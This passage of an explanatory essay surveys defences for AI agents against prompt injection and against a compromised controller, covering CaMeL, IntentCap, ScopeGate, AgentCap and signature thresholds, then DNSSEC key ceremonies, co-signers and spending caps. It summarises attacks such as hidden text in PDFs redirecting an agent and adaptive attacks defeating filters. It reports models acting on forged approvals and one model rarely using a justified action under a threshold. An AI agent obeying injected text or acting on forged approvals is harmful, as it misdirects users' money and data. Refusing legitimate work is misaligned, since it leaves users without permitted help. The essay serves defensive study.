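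The protection reduces how many tasks agents complete, since the first model has to plan without seeing the data. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The tests ran without any policies on values, so they provide little evidence about protection against a false invoice that changes only an amount or an account number. One of the paper's authors also worked on the original CaMeL.

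Outside tests broadly agree. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, let an attacking program revise its hidden text according to whether earlier versions had worked. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini then let 28% through. Of the ten defences they tried, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary task completion on four of five models. A smaller test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found the same trade. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of tasks. A rival defence called PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90%. (All the attack rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 cases.)

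Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside material, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time with such requests, and at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the action. By that measure, "Pay this month's bills" is safer than "Deal with my inbox", although the agent would still take the details from the mail.

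### Turning a request into permissions

*CAPMAS* has a central identity provider write the grant. The provider compares the user's request with descriptions of all the available permissions, selects the closest matches up to a limit, and puts them in a macaroon that agents can narrow further. With a limit of ten, the selection contained everything the task needed for 90.9% of requests on a dataset with 1,217 tools, and for 92.3% on one with 3,176. A large language model making the selection on the smaller dataset did so for 37.4%.

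The paper reports that this cuts unnecessary privileges by 99.5% compared with passing on all of the user's privileges. On the smaller dataset, though, 75.6% of the permissions granted were still unnecessary. Both figures can be true because ten permissions are a small share of 1,217, even if seven or eight of the ten are unnecessary. Whether those seven or eight matter depends on what they allow, and in the DelegateGuard test even one extra destination mattered.

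Raising the limit on permissions gives more requests everything they need, but it also grants more unnecessary permissions. With a limit of three permissions, only 67.7% of requests got everything they needed. A limit of 60 raised that to 96.9%, but 95.4% of the permissions granted were unnecessary.

*CAPMAS* reports ten complete runs and some speed measurements, but no attack experiment. Narrowing a token took about a thirtieth as long as OAuth token exchange. That saving is hard to notice at present because a full request took 10.8 seconds on average, about ten of them spent on the language model.

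IntentCap, the system in Zheng, Zhang and Mao's *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), has a language model propose permissions and a fixed program check where each part of them came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. The table contents may come from the PDFs, but the repository name must come from the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, the checker finds no match in the user's request and rejects the permission.

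Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four public benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 ordinary actions in a separate test. When they treated all input as equally trusted, regardless of source, the checker accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). Most of the protection evidently came from distinguishing between sources. But replaying events can't show what would happen after a refusal, and Zheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and complete runs under attack to future work.

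### Checking the values in each call

An agent with valid permission to make payments can still pay the wrong person. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before the tool runs. If the model supplies a stranger's account number in the correct format, the toolkit passes it on unless the developer has added a check.

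The paper's own check, ScopeGate, refuses any tool, account or amount that the operator's policy does not allow. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see the reasons for earlier refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An early version had let through an amount that wasn't a valid number, which shows that enforcement points can contain bugs too. According to the paper, no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that corrupts the call could then corrupt the policy as well.

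Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combined a check on values with short-lived tokens. Each tool call needs its own signed token, which lasts seconds and permits a set number of uses. Before issuing one, the system checks whether protected values, such as a payment's recipient, appear in material the policy trusts. They tested it on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another public benchmark:

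| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. CaMeL lowered it more in the tests above, but the studies used different models and set-ups, so the results aren't directly comparable.

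Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao traced the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o. Some succeeded just by getting the model to write a certain reply, which no check on tools can prevent. In the others, the enforcement point applied the policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete. It had not marked the value the attack used as protected, or had not marked the field the attack arrived through as untrusted.

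The two researchers wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the benchmarks' tool descriptions and, for AgentDojo, its list of user tasks, an advantage that a company may not have. They finalized the policies before running any attacks. Progent, a competing system in which the model writes the policy as it goes, completed 68.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, against 78.4% for AgentCap, and let more attacks through. Part of that gap may come from the researchers knowing the tasks in advance. Despite the researchers' care, a program that looks for contradictions in the rules found that one policy had made the "delete customer" function impossible to use.

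### Signatures and false approvals

Requiring several signers adds a check outside the model of another kind. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. An agent may pass on a false message that the claim is approved, but the payment tool acts only on a valid set of signatures. They define the authority cut of an action x as the size of the smallest group that can authorise it:

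κ(x) = the smallest |Q| among the groups Q that the policy accepts

κ is 1 with a single signer and 2 when approval requires any two of three signers. In the second case, an attacker who has compromised only one signer cannot produce a valid approval of a false claim.

This holds only if the signers control their keys independently and honest signers refuse to approve claims they cannot support. If one administrator can use all three keys, there is effectively only one signer.

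The authority cut did not predict what the models would request. In several cases where too few signers were compromised to produce a valid false approval, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the action 40–50% of the time. In a separate experiment with 48 tasks, the models received approvals with invalid signatures. Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool checks the signatures itself, so by design it carried out none of these requests.

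Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when enough signers are compromised to meet the threshold. With Llama, false claims went through in every such case and in none where fewer were compromised. They treat this as a check on the mechanism rather than a finding about models in general, because Llama was the only model to pass a pilot that selected partly for the expected behaviour. A threshold can also stop legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule in an earlier experiment, Claude used the action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

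### What the experiments took for granted

Every one of these systems relies on some component that the attacker cannot touch:

| System or study | What it assumes is sound | Nearest test of a failure there |
|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | The adapter, the data labels and the enforcement point | Mistaken grants and labels |
| Multi-CaMeL | The user's request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter | None |
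| CAPMAS | The identity provider, the services and the agents' ordinary code | How often the provider selects the wrong permissions |
| IntentCap | The programs that read the user's intent, label sources and check permissions | Removing the distinctions between sources |
| AgentCap | The policy, the signing keys and the enforcement point | A search for contradictions in the policy |
| ScopeGate | The operator's policy, the tools and the software around the model | Attempts to get around the check |
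| Zhu and colleagues | The policy and the program that verifies signatures | Compromised signers |

None of the seven includes an attacker who takes over the root issuer or the policy's author, or a company that misuses either position. *CAPMAS* acknowledges that its identity provider is a single point of failure but does not simulate its failure. *AutoDojo*, which attacks other people's defences, also assumes that nobody has tampered with them. One reason to omit such an attack is that its result is known in advance, since a system that faithfully enforces its policy will also enforce a malicious one. Less obvious effects remain unmeasured, such as how long a malicious grant would go unnoticed, or how much of the damage an independent limit at the bank would prevent.

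The experiments mostly cover cases like Ana's assistant being deceived, and sometimes cases like one part of it being compromised. They provide almost no evidence about what happens when the controller is compromised or dishonest.

The evidence is also weaker than the many zeros suggest. Tran-Truong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested their ideas on tasks they wrote themselves, as did ScopeGate. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used public benchmarks but ran each condition once. If ScopeGate's 29 blocked calls were a random sample of all possible attacks, a true failure rate of nearly 10% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. Real attackers choose their attacks deliberately and can make more than 29 attempts.

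## Ways to take the root out of one controller's hands

Protecting Ana from a compromised or dishonest company means taking away the company's power to issue any token it likes on its own.

The oldest advice on how to do this is the separation of privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of two keys in different hands.

### How many people a task needs

Businesses call the same idea separation of duty. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, define a static policy by a number k: no k − 1 users may together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task. If P is the set of permissions the task needs, then for every group G of k − 1 users:

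P ⊈ the combined permissions of the users in G

One example, from a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson, is a purchase in four steps: order the goods, match the invoice to the order, confirm the delivery, and authorise the payment. Suppose Dana can order goods and match invoices, Eli can confirm deliveries, and Farah can authorise payments. No two of them hold all four permissions, so a purchase needs all three people. If Dana goes on holiday and a manager gives Eli both of her permissions, Eli and Farah can complete a purchase by themselves.

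A static policy restricts only which rights a person holds at one time. Suppose Bob places an order, and his employer then replaces his right to order with the right to authorise payments. He can now approve the payment for his own order, although he never held both rights at once. A dynamic policy prevents this by recording who performed each step of each order. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for a job at random, so that two would-be thieves could not count on working together.

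Li and colleagues proved that checking a static policy is coNP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long for a large organisation in the worst case. Companies usually group permissions into roles and forbid anyone to hold certain roles together. A computer can quickly check whether anyone breaks that rule. Checking whether the rule forces k people to cooperate is also coNP-complete, but standard solvers can often do it in practice.

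The definition also leaves out the administrator who assigns the permissions. He may hold none of the four, but he can give all four to one account. A better count for judging a root includes every route to the same result:

people needed in practice = the smallest number needed to use the key, change the rule, update the software or administer the machines

If a payment needs three signers, but two engineers can release new signing software and one administrator can log in to all the signing servers, then the administrator alone can make a payment.

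### Giving up the root after set-up

The most direct way to deal with a root is to stop having one while the system runs. seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, makes this possible. When the computer starts, the kernel keeps the little memory it needs and gives the first program capabilities to all the remaining resources. In a device with a fixed design, such as a drone's flight computer, that program can be a loader that does the following:

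1. It reads a list, which the developers wrote in advance, of every component and the capabilities each should have.
2. It creates the components and the channels between them.
3. It gives each component the capabilities on the list.
4. It starts the components and suspends itself.

The standard loader stops running without emptying its own table of capabilities, so some of its power stays in memory, unused. This is safe as long as no component has a capability that could restart the loader or read its memory, and a correct list grants no such capability. An attacker who then takes over the drone's camera software gets the camera's capabilities but has no running loader to trick into issuing more.

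Someone can still install a different list and restart the machine, so in practice the root has moved to whoever holds the manufacturer's update key or can open the case. The design also suits only systems whose needs rarely change.

Ana's orchestrator has to keep issuing tokens, but her company could still give up part of its power. Ana could log in to her bank herself, have it issue a one-year token for payments of up to $200 to the electricity company, and change her password so that her company's stored copy no longer works. Her company would still have the token but would no longer hold the root. To add the water company, Ana would have to log in again.

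### Keeping the root offline under several custodians

A root needed only occasionally can stay switched off the rest of the time. The best-documented example protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the addresses computers use. An extension called DNSSEC signs DNS answers so that computers can detect forgeries, and each chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. ICANN (2026), the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, calls this key the system's trust anchor.

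ICANN's affiliate PTI operates the key under the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the group of functions that includes managing the root. The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices in secure facilities. To activate a device, the operator needs three of seven custodians, called crypto officers. They must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, the top-level file of the DNS.

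IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the meetings at which the operator uses the key, usually four a year. In outline, a meeting works like this:

1. At least three crypto officers join the operator's staff at a facility.
2. The officers use their own physical keys to open deposit boxes there, which contain the credentials for the device.
3. They insert three credentials, one at a time, and stay for as long as the device is active.
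4. The device signs the working keys that Verisign will use to sign the root zone for the next three months.
5. The staff switch the device off and return everything to sealed, numbered bags.

A separate group of seven people holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild the key, and all seven must prove once a year that they still have their shares.

In October 2026, the operator replaced the root key for only the second time. In *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, Arends (2026) had told network operators to expect the change. The operator had generated the new key in April 2024 and published the public half in January 2025, and it began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (JPRS, 2026), a notice from the registry for Japan's .jp names. ICANN had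 received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The custodians have less control than you would expect from the threshold. They carry keys to boxes in the operator's building, and the policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open, on film, if the custodians can't attend before the current signatures expire. Staff can then use the root key with no custodian present. If the facilities are unavailable, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it as the new trust anchor.

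A new key has no effect until it is trusted by resolvers, the computers other people run to look up names for users. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many resolvers update automatically, but accept a new key only after observing it for a period in the root zone, signed by the current key. If the root's operator has lost the current key, these resolvers won't accept a temporary one automatically. Resolver operators or their software suppliers would have to install it themselves, and they could refuse.

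Verisign also keeps some power because it signs the root zone every day with its working keys. Someone who misused those keys could sign false entries without attending a ceremony.

### Requiring an independent co-signer

Ana's agents may need to pay several times a week, which is too often for a ceremony. A second signer who is always available can check each payment instead. Designers of cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents have a strong reason to want one, because whoever has the signing key controls the money and nobody can reverse a completed transfer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the key as a bearer asset in this sense and links this to a shift towards threshold and multi-party signing.

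In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that such wallets should aim for "bounded autonomy", which means widening the range of actions people can safely delegate rather than maximizing agents' freedom. Gong expects early experiments to take place on blockchains, where a program can control an account without the identity checks and contracts a bank requires.

Suppose Ana has a wallet that needs two signatures, one from her agent and one from a policy service. A payment would go through these steps:

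1. The agent proposes $120 for the electricity company and signs the transaction.
2. The policy service decodes the transaction itself, without relying on the agent's description, and compares it with Ana's saved payees and this month's total.
3. If the payment is within her rules, the service signs. If the amount is over $200, it first asks Ana on her phone and shows her the decoded recipient and amount.
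4. The wallet pays only if both signatures are valid.

The agent's company can no longer pay alone, and neither can the policy service, but either can block a payment. How much Ana gains depends on who runs the second signer:

| Second signer | Agent deceived | Agent's server compromised | Company dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy service run by the same company | Stops payments outside the rules | Helps unless the attacker also reaches the service | No protection |
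| Policy service run by another company | Stops payments outside the rules | Stops payments outside the rules | Helps unless the two companies collude |
| Ana's phone, using the company's app | Helps if she reads the request | Helps if the attacker can't change the app | Little protection, because the company can change the app |
| A device from another maker, with its own screen | Helps if she reads the request | Helps if she reads the request | Helps if she reads the request |

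A credential broker that enforces its own policy belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on who runs it.

A recovery key can undo the split in authority. Many designs add a third key in case a phone is lost, and accept any two of the three. If the company stores the recovery key for Ana's convenience, it holds two keys and can pay without her.

A second signer also needs to know what Ana wanted. Algithami proposes a common format for stating a transaction's purpose and a standard record of the rule that allowed the transaction. The format would let a policy service compare a request with its purpose, and the record would help Ana find out later why the service signed. Both are on a research agenda and are not yet established standards.

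### Limits that the controller cannot quickly change

A limit enforced by the bank differs from a second signer because it applies no matter how many valid signatures a payment has. Cryptocurrency accounts can have a similar limit. Algithami points to ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard that lets a program control what an account authorises, so an owner can write a spending cap into the account.

A cap is useful against a controller only if the controller can't raise it at once. Suppose Ana's bank lets her company pay out at most $300 in any 24 hours. Anyone with access to the account can lower the cap immediately, but raising it takes three days. The bank tells Ana about each request, and she can cancel it. If she stops an attacker after t days, where t is less than the delay, then:

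loss ≤ $300 × (number of complete days in t + 1)

Suppose the account holds $10,000 and an attacker takes over the company's systems at noon on Monday. He pays himself $300 and asks the bank to raise the cap to $10,000. If Ana cancels the request and cuts off the company on Tuesday evening, he has taken a second $300 by then, and she loses $600. If she is travelling and reads nothing until Friday, he takes $900 by Wednesday and the other $9,100 when the new cap takes effect at noon on Thursday.

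The cap and the delay restrain the company whether it is compromised, dishonest or deceived, so the bank does not need to know which. A co-signer that misjudges a request can approve the wrong payment, but the cap still limits the amount. A thief who stays under $300 a day can keep stealing until someone notices.

Every other change that loosens the controls needs the same delay, including adding a payee, changing the address for Ana's alerts, registering a new phone and shortening the delay itself. Otherwise the attacker will start with a change that takes effect immediately. Railway had this kind of gap because its 48-hour delay on deleting data applied to people using its website but not to programs.

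Resolvers that update their trusted keys automatically apply a similar delay to the DNS root, normally accepting a new key only after it has been visible in the root zone for 30 days. A thief with the current root key could sign false records immediately, but he could not make these resolvers trust a new key of his own until the delay had passed, which would give others time to react.

The bank still has full power over the account, because its staff can change the rule or ignore it. On a blockchain, whoever can replace the account's program has the same power. Making the program permanent removes that power, but then nobody can fix mistakes in it.

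### Does the root only move?

Any of these designs may only move the root to whoever can change the quorum, update the software or administer the servers. Multichain had several signing servers, but they were in one person's cloud account, so in practice only one person was needed to sign. Ana's phone adds no protection against a dishonest company that can send it a new version of the app overnight.

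The sceptic's point also applies to arrangements that look well separated. Gong notes that an agent may rely on a model, a data provider and a wallet operator, each of which may depend on software or cloud services that others control. Two signers from different companies may therefore share a supplier. Bybit's signers had separate keys but all used the same web page to see what they were signing.

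In other cases, the root moves to someone who is less able to misuse it, mainly because of delay, public records and separate organisations.

A delay gives others a chance to object before a harmful change takes effect, though one person may still be able to start it. Suppose the engineers who maintain a signing program must publish each update a week before the signers install it. A dishonest engineer can still write a bad update, but he has to show it to everyone first, which helps only if someone examines it during that week.

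Public logs expose misuse after it happens. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and a dishonest one could issue a false certificate for a bank. Major browsers now reject most certificates without proof that they were entered in public logs. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it would have trouble using it secretly because the bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name. The first victims may lose money before the bank reacts, so logs are better at deterring an authority with a reputation to protect than at stopping a thief who has broken into one.

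Separate organisations help if each can refuse to cooperate. The DNS operator's staff can drill open the boxes, but they can't force resolver operators to install a new key. The operator also holds its ceremonies in public, and IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception. These audits are good evidence that the operator has followed its rules, but they don't prevent it from breaking them later.

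*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram archived in 2008, would have separated control more strongly by dividing the root key among several organisations. Drilling open the boxes in one building would not have been enough to use the key. But the operator would also have found it harder to continue during an emergency that kept those organisations apart.

Someone higher up may still be able to change the rules, as in the example of O'Hara and file X. Saltzer and Schroeder named two ways to govern such changes. Under hierarchical control, another authorization governs each authorization, which produces a tree with someone at the top. Under self control, an authorization contains its own list of who may change it. If a wallet requires three of the same five signatures both to pay and to change its rules, an attacker has no higher quorum to capture. Self control removes only this route to the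 root, because the underlying software and machines still have administrators.

### What it costs

Adding a signer reduces theft but can make it easier to lose access. Suppose that in a given year the owner of each key has a 3% chance of losing it, a thief has a 2% chance of stealing it, and all these events are independent. These figures are only illustrative:

| Arrangement | Chance that the owner loses access | Chance that a thief can sign |
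|---|---|---|
| One key | 3% | 2% |
| Two keys, both required | 5.9% | 0.04% |
| Three keys, any two required | 0.26% | 0.12% |

Requiring both of two keys cuts the risk of theft by a factor of 50 but almost doubles the risk of being locked out. Requiring any two of three keys lowers both risks compared with using one key, but only if the owner can find three places or people to hold them that won't fail together.

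Emergencies are harder to handle when several people must act. IANA's policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is a long time if a thief already has the key. Its emergency procedures allow faster action, partly by letting staff proceed without custodians. Any quorum design faces this tradeoff between speed and security, because dishonest staff, or an attacker impersonating staff, can also use a faster emergency route.

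*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) also describes ordinary disruptions to the ceremonies. ICANN postponed the first change of the root key from 2017 to 2018 because it could not tell whether enough resolvers were ready. During the pandemic, custodians had to attend remotely. The operator created a replacement key in 2023 but had to retire it because support for the devices holding it had ended.

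The operator coped with the pandemic by signing further ahead. The ceremonies of April 2020 and February 2021 each covered three quarters instead of one. This kept the DNS working, but the operator then held signatures it could release later without asking the custodians again. IANA's policy therefore requires the operator to store such signatures securely, and both the root key operator and the operator of the working keys must agree to the arrangement.

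Another drawback is that people may approve requests by habit, as Tomašev and colleagues warned. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to use judgment. If Ana uses that chance for only one request in five, she will catch about one false payment in five, however good the cryptography is. She would do better to let the bank's cap handle routine bills and approve only rare changes, such as a new payee or a higher limit.

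### When one owner may keep the root

For many people and small systems, these drawbacks outweigh the benefit. A single owner may reasonably keep the root when the assets are their own, the possible loss is modest or reversible, and no one else who is both reliable and independent is available. Someone who writes a home automation program for herself doesn't need a neighbour to co-sign each change. She is better off with tokens that give each part limited access, a backup of the root key, and a device that keeps the key away from her everyday software.

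The case is weaker for a company that holds the root for its customers, because the customers bear much of the loss while the company decides how much to spend on preventing it. One break-in can also affect all the customers at once. A start-up with three employees may still have no realistic way to run a quorum, but it can avoid holding the root by letting customers log in at the bank and storing only the narrow tokens the bank issues.

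### Finding the real controller

The following questions help find out who controls a system, whatever its diagram of keys shows. In the first column of answers, Ana's company still stores her master login. The second assumes that she has made some changes:

- She has changed her password and no longer shares it with the company.
- The bank accepts the company's root tokens only if a hardware device from another maker has also signed them. She signs one each month after reading it on the device's screen.
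- The bank enforces the $300 cap and the three-day delay, and sends alerts and password resets to a phone number that the assistant can't reach.

| Question | Ana's system now | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the root alone? | The company, or anyone who takes over the orchestrator | Ana, through her own login |
| Who can change the limits or the list of signers? | The company | Ana, after three days, or the bank's staff |
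| Who can update the software that signs or checks? | The company for signing, the bank for checking | The company and the device maker for their own parts, the bank for checking |
| Who administers the machines and can reset the logins? | The company, and possibly anyone who can read Ana's mail | The company for its own servers, the bank for her account |
| Who decides what the signers see? | The company | The device maker |
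| Who could stop a harmful change before it takes effect? | Nobody | Ana, if she reads the alert in time |
| Who holds records that the company can't edit? | The bank, for payments only | The bank, for payments, root tokens and changes to the limits |

The company appears in almost every row of the first column, so having three sub-agents doesn't change who controls the system. In the second column, Ana and the bank control the money, though the bank already could because it holds the account. With a monthly token, the company could still pay the wrong bill, up to $300 a day.

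The changes protect only the bank account. If the mail service still accepts tokens that the company can issue by itself, the company controls Ana's mail, and she needs to go through the questions again for that service.
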